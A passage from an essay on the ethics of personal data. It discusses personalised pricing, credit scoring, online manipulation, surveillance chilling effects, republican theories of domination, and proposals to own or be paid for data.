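No real company knows exactly the most each customer would pay. The best evidence of what a company can do comes from Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022). The recruitment site ZipRecruiter let them quote random monthly prices to new business customers and then test a pricing model on a second group. The site had been charging $99. The model estimated that the most profitable single price was $327, which would raise profit by 55 per cent, and that personalised prices would raise it by a further 19 per cent. Compared with the $327 price, personalised prices would leave customers worse off overall, but more than 60 per cent of them would gain, especially smaller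 firms.

That majority gains only compared with $327, which the site wasn't charging before the experiment. Most of the extra profit came from learning how customers in general respond to prices, which doesn't require charging each of them a different price. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises a study of ride-hailing that traces most of the harm to riders and drivers back to the platform's market power. Where several sellers hold the same data, they can use it to undercut one another. Personal data therefore seems most dangerous when held by a company whose customers have no alternative.

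Regulators have shown that companies can personalise prices, but not how often they do. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that suppliers of pricing tools could use shoppers' locations, browsing and mouse movements, and that the suppliers it examined had at least 250 clients. Its examples were hypothetical. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of the page.

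The best-known real test of personalized pricing involved the grocery delivery service Instacart (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Consumer Reports and two other groups asked volunteers to shop for identical baskets at the same time, and analysed 193 of the results. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23 per cent. Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random without using personal data, and the test could not disprove this. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Delta and Walmart, to explain how they set prices, but it has not announced any findings.

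The FTC's orders also cover pay. A delivery company that knows which drivers have accepted low offers could keep making them low offers. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the FTC chairman is concerned companies may look for the lowest pay an individual worker will accept. The driver would then be in the same position as the shop's customers in the last row of the table, but with more to lose, because wages pay for everything else.

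### Sorting people

Companies also use data to decide whom to deal with and on what terms. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay later. Its model used only facts that any website can record, such as the customer's type of device, her email provider and whether she typed her name in lower case. Given one customer who paid and one who failed to pay, the model would correctly pick out the one who failed to pay 69.6 per cent of the time. A credit bureau's score would do so 68.3 per cent of the time, and the two combined 73.6 per cent.

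These predictions are far from certain, since guessing would be right half the time, but they are accurate enough to be worth using. They support the German judges' refusal to call any data insignificant. Few customers would suspect that how they use capital letters could affect whether they get credit.

In 2024, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* on a Chevrolet owner whose insurance had gone up by 21 per cent. An agent told him that one reason was his file at the data broker LexisNexis. He asked for the file, which ran to 258 pages and listed 640 trips that he and his wife had taken, with every hard brake and sharp acceleration. General Motors had collected the data through the car. He had not knowingly agreed to this, and because he didn't know his driving was being recorded, he couldn't adjust it in response.

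Such sorting can also help people, which is a good reason not to forbid it. Careful drivers pay less if insurers can identify them, and a person with no credit history may get a loan because of her email address. But these benefits don't reduce the holder's power, because the insurer still chooses which facts count and the driver has to accept the result.

Data also make a refusal harder to escape. An applicant rejected because a lender's manager dislikes her can try another lender, but if ten lenders buy the same score, she will probably get the same answer from all of them, even if the score is based on a mistake. In a 2013 study of American credit reports, the Federal Trade Commission found that about 5 per cent of consumers had errors in at least one report serious enough to make them pay more for things such as car loans.

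### Influence and manipulation

A company that knows what someone cares about can try to change her mind, which isn't always objectionable. If the patients' forum tells Heron about a new treatment because of what she wrote, it influences her by giving her a reason, and she can judge the treatment for herself.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to make decisions. Online manipulation does this with information technology, by targeting and exploiting people's vulnerabilities as decision-makers. For example, an advertiser might infer from a woman's late-night posts when she is most frightened, and show her an advertisement for an unproven supplement at those hours. The influence works partly because she doesn't know why the advertisement appears when it does. On this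 account, neither persuading someone with reasons nor coercing them with an open threat is manipulation.

The definition may be too narrow because it requires the influence to be hidden. A gambler trying to quit may know that a casino sends him free bets whenever he stays away for a week, and the offers may still work. Susser and colleagues could reply that he doesn't fully understand how the casino chooses its moment, but that seems to miss what is wrong with the offers. Still, their definition covers most of the cases that data newly make possible, since a company can exploit a particular person's weakness only if it knows about it.

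The most cited evidence that companies can use personal data to persuade people effectively is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. They inferred Facebook users' personalities from the pages those users liked, and ran advertisements designed for particular personalities, such as extraverts or introverts. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality produced up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than those that didn't. But the campaign for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people and led to only 390 purchases, so even a large relative increase changed the behaviour of very few people. Critics also pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in ways other than personality.

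Trials in politics have mostly found less. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. One of the rare exceptions occurred when campaigns invested unusually heavily in identifying persuadable voters and faced an opponent with unpopular positions. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* that choosing messages to suit the recipient could beat other strategies by 70 per cent or more. But this advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and using more than one fact about each person didn't increase it.

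Language models can write a different message for every recipient, which might make personal data more useful for persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, facts about some of their 8,587 participants, and found that its tailored messages were not detectably more persuasive than its generic ones. In a smaller experiment, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than against a human debater. Without these facts, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

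*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is a much larger study, with nearly 77,000 British participants and 19 models. Conversations with the models changed people's minds, but personalising those conversations increased the effect by less than one percentage point on average. The models' training and instructions made much more difference. Newer models may use personal facts more skilfully. On present evidence, though, whoever runs a good model has the power to persuade, and holding personal data on each listener adds fairly little to it.

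Small effects can still decide close elections, and averages may hide a few people whom targeting harms badly. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published in November 2026, would forbid online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising covers minors and sensitive categories of data instead. Omitting the general ban seems a mistake, because the case for protection from targeting is stronger for a gambler than for the average voter.

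### What people stop reading

A data holder can also affect people without contacting them. If Heron learns that the forum sells its posts, she may stop writing about her hands. Lawyers call this a *chilling effect*, in which people refrain from something lawful because they fear the consequences of being watched. In 1983 the German judges only conjectured that surveillance has this effect. Researchers could look for it after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, because very many people learned about the same surveillance in the same week.

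Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had risen to about 3 million a month just before the disclosures of June 2013, and fell to about 2.2 million within two months. The trend also changed, from rising before the disclosures to falling afterwards. Penney's comparison groups of articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same pattern. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar decline in Google searches that people had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the US government.

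The timing supports Penney's explanation but can't prove it. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew extra readers to articles on terrorism, and some of the fall in page views may just be their interest fading. The lasting change in the trend is harder to explain this way, since the news in 2014 gave people plenty of new reasons to read about terrorism. Page views also don't show who stopped reading or why.

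Even if Penney is right, this is an unusual kind of power, because the NSA presumably didn't want people to avoid Wikipedia. But another holder of data could produce the effect deliberately by letting people know that it is watching. The evidence also concerns a state that can arrest people, and most people have less to fear from a forum company. Heron is probably an exception, because she could lose her job if a post reached her employer.

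### Véliz, Zuboff and the limits of prediction

Carissa Véliz argues in *Privacy Is Power* (2020) that people underestimate data by thinking of it mainly as something companies sell. In *Carissa Véliz*, an interview by Hendrix (2021), she follows Bertrand Russell in comparing power to energy, because both can change from one form into another. A company with enough data can make money, and with enough money it can lobby governments. Véliz thinks one task of regulation is to stop such conversions. She also draws on Michel Foucault's idea that the powerful decide what counts as knowledge. When Google classifies a person by age and interests for advertisers, the classification affects how they treat that person, whether or not it is correct.

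Data can also pass to a new holder. Véliz mentions a teacher in Afghanistan who was trying to burn her female students' records in 2021 so that the Taliban wouldn't find them, and the fear that the Taliban would get biometric data on people who had helped the Americans. The original holders had meant these people no harm, but the Taliban could use a list of names against them without any clever analysis.

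Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies such as Google discovered they collected more data about people's behaviour than they needed to improve their services. In her account, they turn this "behavioural surplus" into predictions, which they sell to other businesses. Competition then pushes them to influence people's behaviour, because that is the surest way to make the predictions come true. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a game in which players walk around looking for virtual creatures. Shops and restaurants paid its developer to bring players to their doors. Zuboff calls the resulting power "instrumentarian" and thinks it threatens people's ability to decide their own futures.

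The writer Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that most of technology companies' power comes from monopoly, and that Zuboff takes their sales talk too seriously. They tell advertisers that they can predict and control customers, but they have a commercial reason to say so whether or not it is true. The persuasion trials support him, and so does a scientific competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the teams had thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 families, but their best models were not very accurate and only slightly better than a simple one that used four facts.

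Véliz accepts part of this. She told Hendrix that big data is good for predicting what people will buy tomorrow, because billions of people buy things every day, but bad for predicting terrorism, which is rare. More data can make terrorists harder to find by adding irrelevant information to search through.

The objection damages Zuboff's account, which depends on companies being able to steer people reliably. It matters less for pricing and sorting. ZipRecruiter's model didn't need to be right about each customer to raise profits, and a lender can reject an applicant using a score only slightly better than guessing. Poor prediction may even be worse for the people it misjudges, such as the healthy customers in the supermarket example. A company that misjudges people too often should lose money to competitors, but it can keep making mistakes for a long time if those competitors buy the same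 scores.

### Posner's case against concealment

The argument so far has treated other people's knowledge as a danger to the data subject, but Richard Posner, then a law professor in Chicago, pointed out in *The Right of Privacy* (1978) that people often want privacy to hide facts that others would like to know before dealing with them. A job applicant who conceals his criminal record resembles a seller who conceals a defect in his goods, and the law doesn't usually help sellers do that. Posner thought the law should give people rights over information about themselves only when this is economically efficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of letters of recommendation, which become less frank and so less useful if students can read them. This is a reason to keep them confidential.

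Concealing personal information can hurt third parties. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had asked, white applicants received 7 per cent more replies than similar black applicants before the change and 43 per cent more after it. Employers who could no longer see who had a record seem to have guessed from race, so hiding some people's records hurt black applicants who had none. Similarly, healthy people's insurance premiums may rise when ill people can hide their illness.

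But some concealment differs from hiding a defect. A customer who doesn't tell the shop that she would pay 90 isn't misleading it about what it will get, which is her money. Hagglers normally keep their limits to themselves, and the shop doesn't tell her the lowest price it would accept. By Posner's standard, it may still be better if the shop finds out, because the total in the pricing example rises from 37.5 to 50. That standard measures only total wealth, so a change that leaves customers with nothing can count as an improvement, and the standard can't be used to judge whether the shop has too much power over them.

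Posner's argument about defects also applies to companies that hide their own practices. The FTC's chairman said that people who see a listed price expect everyone else to see the same one (quoted in Hong, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'*, 2026). If so, a shop that secretly personalises prices misleads customers about a fact that would affect whether they buy. The House Oversight Committee (2026) told the FTC that consumers often can't tell whether or how companies use their data to set a price. Secrecy is common even for pricing that doesn't depend on personal data. Britain's competition regulator looked at prices that change with demand and found that most of the businesses it spoke to don't expressly tell consumers how they set those prices (CMA, *dynamic pricing*, 2025).

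Posner would have resisted this conclusion, because he thought businesses had a better claim to secrecy than individuals. A company that can keep its discoveries secret has a reason to invest in making them. This is a fair argument for keeping the details of a pricing formula secret, and the FTC respected it by publishing only hypothetical examples to protect trade secrets. But it doesn't justify hiding that a price is personalised or which kinds of data went into it, because a shop can reveal both without giving its competitors the formula.

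On this point his argument counts more against companies than against most of the people they keep files on. Heron's silence about her illness may affect one employer, which in many countries couldn't lawfully dismiss her for it anyway. But a shop that doesn't disclose how it sets prices affects every customer, and none of them can find this out from her own bill.

The FTC proposed in August 2026 to treat secret personalised pricing as a possible violation of consumer law, though its chairman said the agency has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. The Digital Fairness Act would go further for minors and vulnerable consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would prohibit personalised pricing likely to harm them, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is in one of these groups. Traders wouldn't have to collect more data to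 find out, which is sensible but gives them a reason not to check.

Disclosure should help customers who have other sellers to choose from, because it would let them compare prices and buy elsewhere. The pricing example has only one seller. A monopolist that knew every customer's valuation and disclosed its pricing method would still earn 50 per customer, and its customers would still gain nothing.

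## Why unused power over people can still wrong them

A monopolist that knows the most each customer would pay will probably charge that price. But some data holders never take advantage of anybody. Suppose a new owner buys the company behind Heron's forum, stops selling posts and leaves the old ones on a server that nobody looks at. Heron's premium doesn't rise and she doesn't lose a job, so it isn't obvious that she has a complaint.

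*Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) reports a lecture in which Nissenbaum argued that the problem with data collection is domination, because a collector has the power to curtail people's freedom whether or not it ever does so. She was replying to the view that the law should regulate only the use of data and not its collection, which she calls "big data exceptionalism".

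### Freedom without a master

Nissenbaum was drawing on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recounts one of Pettit's examples, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald, a banker, great power over what his wife Nora may do, but he dotes on her and denies her almost nothing. Pettit thinks Nora is still unfree, because she can do as she likes only while Torvald is happy to let her. She would have a great deal of freedom if freedom were only the absence of interference.

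On Pettit's later definition, B dominates A in a choice to the extent that B has a power to interfere in it that A doesn't control. A controls that power if A has enough influence to settle how, or by what rule, B uses it. In *Privacy in the Republic*, Roberts (2019) gives the example of a smoker who tells his friends to take away any cigarette they see in his mouth. A friend who does so interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because the smoker gave the instruction and can withdraw it.

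Applied to personal data, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is free in a choice only if nobody has a power to interfere in it that she doesn't control.
2. Anyone who holds detailed data about her has the power to interfere in many of her choices.
3. She doesn't control that power.
4. So the holder makes her less free just by having the data.

Roberts imagines someone secretly reading a man's browsing history, finding something shameful and telling a friend, while a third person overhears. None of them does anything more. If the man finds out, liberals can say that he will behave less freely because he knows what others know. If he never finds out, his behaviour stays the same and nobody has interfered in his choices, so liberals have trouble explaining what he lost. Roberts answers that three people can now use the information against him, and he has no say in whether they do.

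### Whether a mere possibility can make someone unfree

The liberal philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily rule a village but prefers to live alone in a cave. If there is almost no chance that he will come down and give orders, the villagers seem almost as free as they would be without him. By the same reasoning, an owner who will almost certainly never open the forum's archive takes almost no freedom from Heron.

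Pettit objects that, on this view, people could make themselves freer by grovelling. Nora could make interference less likely by flattering Torvald and asking only for what he already approves of. Kramer and Carter answer that freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to someone. Suppose the forum's owner would send Heron's post to her employer only if she criticised the site in public. Her secret is safe while she keeps quiet, but she can't both criticise the site and keep her secret. She could do both if the owner didn't have the post. So a liberal can agree that she has lost some freedom without claiming that a power nobody would use makes her unfree.

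This reply is convincing, and it covers most of what people fear from data holders. The two sides still disagree about a holder who would never use the data whatever Heron did. However, nobody can be sure of that about an institution, because its owners and staff change while its files remain. Suppose the chance that someone will misuse the archive is 1 per cent in each year, independently of other years. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one misuse is

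$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

A liberal who considers how a file could be used for as long as it exists therefore has good reason to worry about it, even if it looks harmless today. The republican argument adds most when nobody can estimate the probability of misuse, as is usually the case when people don't know who holds their data.

Roberts discusses a different objection from David Archard, who thinks that someone who is afraid to act merely because others know her secrets has a weak personality and is held back by her own nature. Roberts replies that the reaction is common. In a survey for a British government committee that reported in 1972, respondents ranked privacy as the most important of seven social and civil rights issues. People whom the sociologist Christena Nippert-Eng interviewed cared more about what a privacy violation did to their sense of self than about practical problems,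 such as sorting out identity fraud.

These findings show that people who aren't timid also care about privacy. But they don't show that people mind others' power over them apart from what others might do with it, and Archard never denied that people fear misuse. The findings also don't explain what the man whose browsing history was read in secret has lost, because he feels no anxiety about it. Roberts's theory is supposed to explain his loss too, so it can't rest on anxiety.

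### Doctors, friends and strangers who overhear

Critics of the republican view say it implies that far too many people dominate others. Heron's neurologist and her best friend could both reveal damaging information about her to her employer. If having such information were enough for domination, both would dominate her.

A republican can answer that the law checks the neurologist's power. If he told his patient's employer about her illness, he could lose his licence, and she could sue him or complain to a medical regulator he doesn't control. As a citizen, she also has some influence over the rules. None of this makes disclosure impossible, but it means he can't disclose her illness simply because he feels like it.

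If that is enough for the neurologist, it should also be enough for a company. The forum's owner could keep the archive without dominating Heron if a court could punish misuse, outside auditors could inspect records of who had opened it, and Heron could learn what the auditors found. So the republican argument is an objection to unchecked power, and a holder can sometimes meet it without deleting anything. Hoye and Monaghan go further in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, where they claim, as quoted by IEET, that indiscriminate mass state surveillance is "ipso facto dominating". That seems too strong, unless no safeguard could ever work.

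Friends are harder to explain, because no regulator supervises them. Heron may know equally embarrassing things about her friend, but that limits the friend's power only if the friend has something to hide. It seems better to accept that the friend has some unchecked power over Heron, but that this doesn't wrong her. Heron chose to confide in her friend, and people who trust each other accept such risks. The stranger who overhears the man's secret also gains power over him without doing anything wrong.

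A person can therefore be less free without being wronged. Plausibly, a wrong also requires that someone keeps an unchecked power over others when they could give it up, or let others check it, without an unreasonable burden. The stranger can't forget what he heard, but the forum's owner could delete the archive in an afternoon. He wrongs Heron if he neither deletes it nor lets anyone supervise him.

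Another difficulty is that a powerful organisation may be able to interfere with people before it has any data about them. Horňanová (2024), in *How to be free when the state is watching?*, argues that a state can dominate its citizens by having the capacity for mass surveillance, even if it hasn't used it. If so, it is unclear what collecting the data adds. The best answer is that domination comes in degrees. A file makes interference easier and quicker, and lets the holder act on what people did in the past. A government that starts watching people today can't find out who attended a meeting ten years ago unless somebody kept a record.

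### Checks on states

A state can imprison people, and most of them can't easily leave it. But citizens can vote governments out and take them to court. Courts have traditionally asked claimants to show that someone interfered with them in particular, which is often impossible when the surveillance is secret. Bart van der Sloot argues in *A new approach to the right to privacy* (2018) that the European Court of Human Rights seems to have accepted the republican approach in complex cases about data.

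In two surveillance cases, the European Court of Human Rights considered who could stop an abuse as well as whether one had occurred. The first, *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), concerned a Russian law that required telephone companies to install equipment giving the security services direct access to people's calls. Roman Zakharov, an editor, couldn't prove that anyone had listened to his. The Court let him challenge the system anyway and ruled that it violated the right to private life, partly because the services could intercept calls without showing anyone a judge's authorisation. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the Court accepted that bulk interception can be lawful if there are safeguards at every stage, including independent authorisation at the start, but found that the British system fell short.

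The timing of a check on power matters too. In *A Republican and Collective Approach to the Privacy and Surveillance Issues*, Ritsema van Eck and Houwing (2020) discuss police body cameras. Dutch and Belgian officers could decide when to switch them on. Several American states had passed laws about who could see the recordings, but these applied only once the police already had them. Ritsema van Eck and Houwing think citizens should also have a say in whether officers wear cameras at all.

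On one view, interference isn't arbitrary if it follows established rules that the person affected could have influenced. This test gives minorities little protection, because they may take part in every debate and still lose every vote. A member of an unpopular religious group needs a court that can stop the majority from filming everyone who enters her place of worship.

### Whether leaving a company is a check

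Companies can't imprison anyone, and customers sometimes have real power because they can leave. In January 2021 the messaging service WhatsApp told users to accept new privacy terms within about a month. Its rival Telegram reported 25 million new users in three days, and WhatsApp postponed the deadline until May. But it didn't withdraw the terms, and many people who disliked them stayed because their friends and relatives did.

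Heron could leave the forum, though her old posts would stay on the server, but she can't leave the data broker because she never joined it. Roberts describes a worse case, in which large British construction firms kept a secret database of 3,200 workers they regarded as troublemakers. The police appear to have supplied some of the information, and one worker's file ran to 36 pages. A builder on the list could lose one job after another without learning why. Changing employers was no protection, because the new employer could consult the same list.

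Williams and Raekstad, in *Surveillance Capitalism or Information Republic?* (2022), argue that ordinary people have to submit to corporate surveillance on terms that companies alone decide, and that companies are under pressure to extract more data. That pressure is a reason not to rely on the good intentions of the forum's new owner. If a competitor that sells its users' posts can offer a better site for less money, he may have to choose between selling posts too and closing.

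Hoye and Monaghan think surveillance has become "functionally agentless", because so many organisations collect and exchange data that no single one matters much. If so, Pettit's theory would need revising, because on his account only agents can dominate people. According to IEET's discussion, this is doubtful because Pettit counts companies and other organised groups as agents. Heron can name several organisations with power over her. But Hoye and Monaghan are right that restraining them one at a time may not be enough. Governments can also get around limits on their own surveillance by buying data from brokers, as American intelligence agencies do.

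Hoye and Monaghan propose stronger privacy protection and a dedicated institution to counter surveillance. *Domination by default*, a 2026 dissertation on European case law, argues that the way the two main European courts understand the rights to privacy and data protection has helped enable domination by states and platforms. It calls for much closer scrutiny of platforms.

### The argument from security

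Even if state surveillance dominates people, it might be worth it. The philosopher Kenneth Himma argues in *Why Security Trumps Privacy* (2016) that security should take priority when it conflicts with privacy. Most people would give up their privacy before their lives, and they have to be alive to benefit from privacy. He adds that the main theories of why states have authority appeal to the protection they provide, so a state that put privacy ahead of protecting people's lives would undermine its own justification.

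Adam Moore, who defends a control account of privacy, replies that a typical surveillance programme takes a lot of privacy from everybody for a small and uncertain reduction in risk, so people are not choosing between having no privacy and being dead. They already accept small risks for much less important things, such as driving to a restaurant. Moore adds that people also need security against their own government, which privacy helps to provide. He would let the state search when it can show a judge good evidence against a particular person.

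Moore has the stronger argument about bulk collection. Himma's ranking may be correct when a particular search would prevent a murder, but Moore can allow that search. Republicans can strengthen Moore's reply. They value protection from violence because a violent neighbour can also dominate people, so they can ask whether a programme removes more unchecked power than it creates. A secret programme without independent oversight would probably fail that test, though one with strict controls might pass.

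### Unequal exposure

The law professor Khiara Bridges argues in *The Poverty of Privacy Rights* (2017) that poor mothers in the United States effectively have no right to privacy. She did fieldwork among pregnant women at a public hospital in New York. To get state-funded prenatal care, they had to see social workers and other staff, who asked about their relationships, past violence, diet and money. Women with private insurance could usually see a doctor without any of this. Bridges thinks the state treats poverty as a sign of bad character and so assumes that poor mothers need watching.

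Fieldwork at one hospital can't show how common such questioning is. Some of the questions are useful, since a woman whose partner hits her may need help. But the patients couldn't refuse to answer without risking their care, and the people who received their answers could report the patients to child protection services. A richer woman could answer the same question about violence with much less to fear.

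Scott Skinner-Thompson makes a related argument about minorities in *Privacy at the Margins* (2020). After the September 11 attacks, for example, New York police sent informants into mosques and Muslim student groups. He also argues that American courts treat privileged people's privacy claims more favourably. The wrestler Hulk Hogan won a $140 million verdict over a published sex tape, while less famous victims of similar exposure often got little or nothing. These comparisons are suggestive, but the cases differ in other ways, including how much money the defendant had.

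The same kind of fact can also give whoever holds it more power over some people than over others. In 1997 a police officer in Pennsylvania told Marcus Wayman, an 18-year-old, that if he didn't tell his grandfather he was gay, the officer would. Wayman killed himself that day. A threat to reveal that a teenager was straight would have been meaningless. This power depends on what other people would do with the fact, so a rule that gives everyone's data the same protection can still leave some people much more exposed than others.

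In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make a more sweeping claim about inequality. They call the appropriation of data from people's lives "data colonialism" and argue that companies now treat those lives as colonisers treated land, as a resource free to take. They compare terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a document Spanish conquerors used to demand submission from people who couldn't understand its language.

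That comparison is apt, but most of the others are strained. Colonisers killed and enslaved enormous numbers of people. Couldry and Mejias acknowledge the difference in violence and say they are comparing colonialism's function, which was to appropriate resources. But people who lost their land could no longer live on it, whereas people still have their data after a company copies it. Under the thesis, a wealthy Californian who uses a search engine is also in the same position as people in formerly colonised countries.

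It works better for cases like Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which scanned Kenyans' irises in return for cryptocurrency worth about $50. That sum meant far more to many of them than it would have to most Americans. Kenya suspended the project in 2023, and its High Court ordered the data deleted in 2025. "Domination" describes the wrong there at least as well, and it also explains why the court's intervention mattered.

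### When privacy protects the powerful

Privacy can protect the weak, but it can also protect people who dominate others. Liberal theory traditionally treated the household as part of the private sphere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and held that the state should largely leave that sphere alone. Until the mid-1970s, American law generally didn't let prosecutors charge a man with raping his wife, and police often treated violence in marriage as a family matter. The legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon concluded in the 1980s that the right to privacy lets men "oppress women one at a time".

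MacKinnon also applied the criticism to abortion. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to refuse to pay for most abortions for poor women. She argued that the ruling followed from treating abortion as a private matter, because a right to be left alone does not entitle anyone to assistance.

Anita Allen argued in *Uneasy Access* (1988) that women have had too much of the wrong kinds of privacy, such as imposed modesty and isolation at home, and too little of the right kinds, such as time to themselves and control over their own bodies. A violent husband's home may be private from the neighbours, but his wife has no privacy from him if he reads her letters and checks where she goes. If she leaves, she may need a shelter that keeps its address secret.

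Allen's answer is convincing as long as privacy belongs to individuals rather than households. MacKinnon's point about money still holds, since a woman who can't afford an abortion gains little when the state stays out of her decision. That shows she needs other rights too, but it isn't a reason to take away her right to privacy.

Companies sometimes justify their secrecy as Torvald might have justified his, by saying that what they do with their own files is their own business. The unequal power between companies and the people in their files is a good reason to reject this. Heron has a strong claim to keep information about her hands from the broker, much stronger than the broker's claim to keep her score from her, because the broker can damage her career with what it knows, and she mainly wants its information to defend herself.

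People can wrong each other by invading privacy even when neither has more power. If two equally powerful neighbours secretly read each other's diaries, each wrongs the other, although neither gains an advantage. The motel owner wronged the guests he watched even if he could never have used what he saw. But unequal power can give someone a complaint even when nobody has read anything, or when the facts are too dull for their disclosure to be embarrassing. It also affects what she can demand. An apology and a promise might be enough from the neighbour. The forum's owner has already promised not to sell Heron's posts, but she can still reasonably ask that someone else be able to stop him.

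## Who should decide about data: individuals, owners, trustees or publics

If someone else should be able to stop the forum's owner, it isn't obvious who. Heron herself could, if the law made her the owner of her data or entitled her to wages for producing it. A court could, by enforcing a duty of loyalty to her, or a public body could, answering to everyone the data affect. These arrangements would leave the company with very different amounts of power.

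### Owning data

Giving people property rights in their data is probably the most popular proposal. Senator John Kennedy introduced an Own Your Own Data Act in the US Congress in 2019, and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang wants companies to pay users a "data dividend". In *Democratic Data*, Viljoen sets out the case for such schemes before criticising it. Owners could refuse to hand over their data, buyers and sellers could bargain over the terms, and some of the profit would go to the people whose data create it. Mainz (2021) notes in *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer* that start-ups such as CitizenMe and Datawallet already let people sell data about themselves.

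It is harder to explain why people would own such data. The philosopher Francis Cheneval appeals to John Locke, who held that people own themselves and come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Mainz replies that this leads to a dilemma. If labour creates the ownership, a broker that processes data about Heron before she does anything with them becomes their owner. If she owns the data just because she owns herself, nobody else can gain a share by working on them. Cheneval then can't explain how people come to own part of the data about others, as he thinks they do.

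Much data also describes several people. A debt record describes a lender and a borrower, and a genetic test reveals information about a whole family. Suppose Heron writes in a post that her sister has the same symptoms. If selling the post requires both sisters' permission, each can stop the other from selling her own story. But if either can sell it alone, the other has no protection. Lawmakers could specify which uses need whose agreement, but those rules would then determine who decides, and calling anyone the owner would add little.

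Mainz points out that a data market doesn't require ownership. Someone can buy a vote by paying the voter to do something, even if nobody owns votes as property. A company could likewise pay Heron to give it access to information. *Personal Data as a Human Right*, by Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), rejects the market itself. It argues that personal data are too closely tied to human dignity to be traded as a commodity, and proposes limits that people can't waive by consenting. A ban on all sales seems too strict, since a patient should surely be allowed to sell a memoir of her illness to a publisher. But some limits are easier to defend, especially where people sell because they are poor.

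The payments would also be small. Meta (2026), in *Meta Reports Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results*, gives a profit of $60.458 billion for 2025 and an average of 3.58 billion daily users in December. If the company gave its users the whole profit, each would receive

$$\frac{\$60.458\ \text{billion}}{3.58\ \text{billion}} \approx \$17$$

for the year, or less than five cents a day. Leaving out a one-off tax charge raises this to about $21. Some very poor users would welcome the money, but a market wouldn't divide it equally, because advertisers pay much more to reach rich people.

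A market might not even pay the average. Once the supermarket in the earlier example has data from 10,000 volunteers, one more barely improves its predictions. It can manage without any one of them, so it can offer each person next to nothing.

If people owned their data, companies would have less power over those who refused to sell it. But people who sold their data would have less claim to it than before, and the buyer could say it had paid for the data. The buyer could also be the state. Viljoen describes how US immigration authorities bought access to location data from a broker, though they might have needed a warrant to get such data from phone companies. A property right would therefore give most people a little compensation and preserve, or even increase, the power of whoever holds their data.

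### Paying people for producing data

In *Radical Markets* (2018), the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed treating data as labour. They call the present system "technofeudalism", because users' unpaid work makes a few other people rich. One attraction of their proposal is that people whose data are worth little separately could bargain together.

Some data is well described as labour. Someone who labels images for an AI company or writes careful film reviews has done work, and it is reasonable to ask who gets paid for it. But much of what brokers collect doesn't fit that description. Heron's phone may record her trips to the pharmacy, but she isn't doing work by walking there or by having numb hands.

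Even people who clearly worked to produce data usually don't get the money when access to it is sold. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, only 7 of which paid the original creators. Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for access to posts that Reddit users wrote for free. Reddit had more than 70 million daily visitors when the deal became public in 2024, so sharing all the money equally among them would have given each less than a dollar a year. Book authors do better. The publisher HarperCollins licensed titles for $5,000 each and split the money equally with the authors.

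One exception is the French newspaper *Le Monde*, whose journalists get 25 per cent of its revenue from such deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this to the journalists' union, and say that unions for people who merely supply data are only beginning. Unlike most data subjects, the journalists had the advantage of already working for the same employer and knowing one another.

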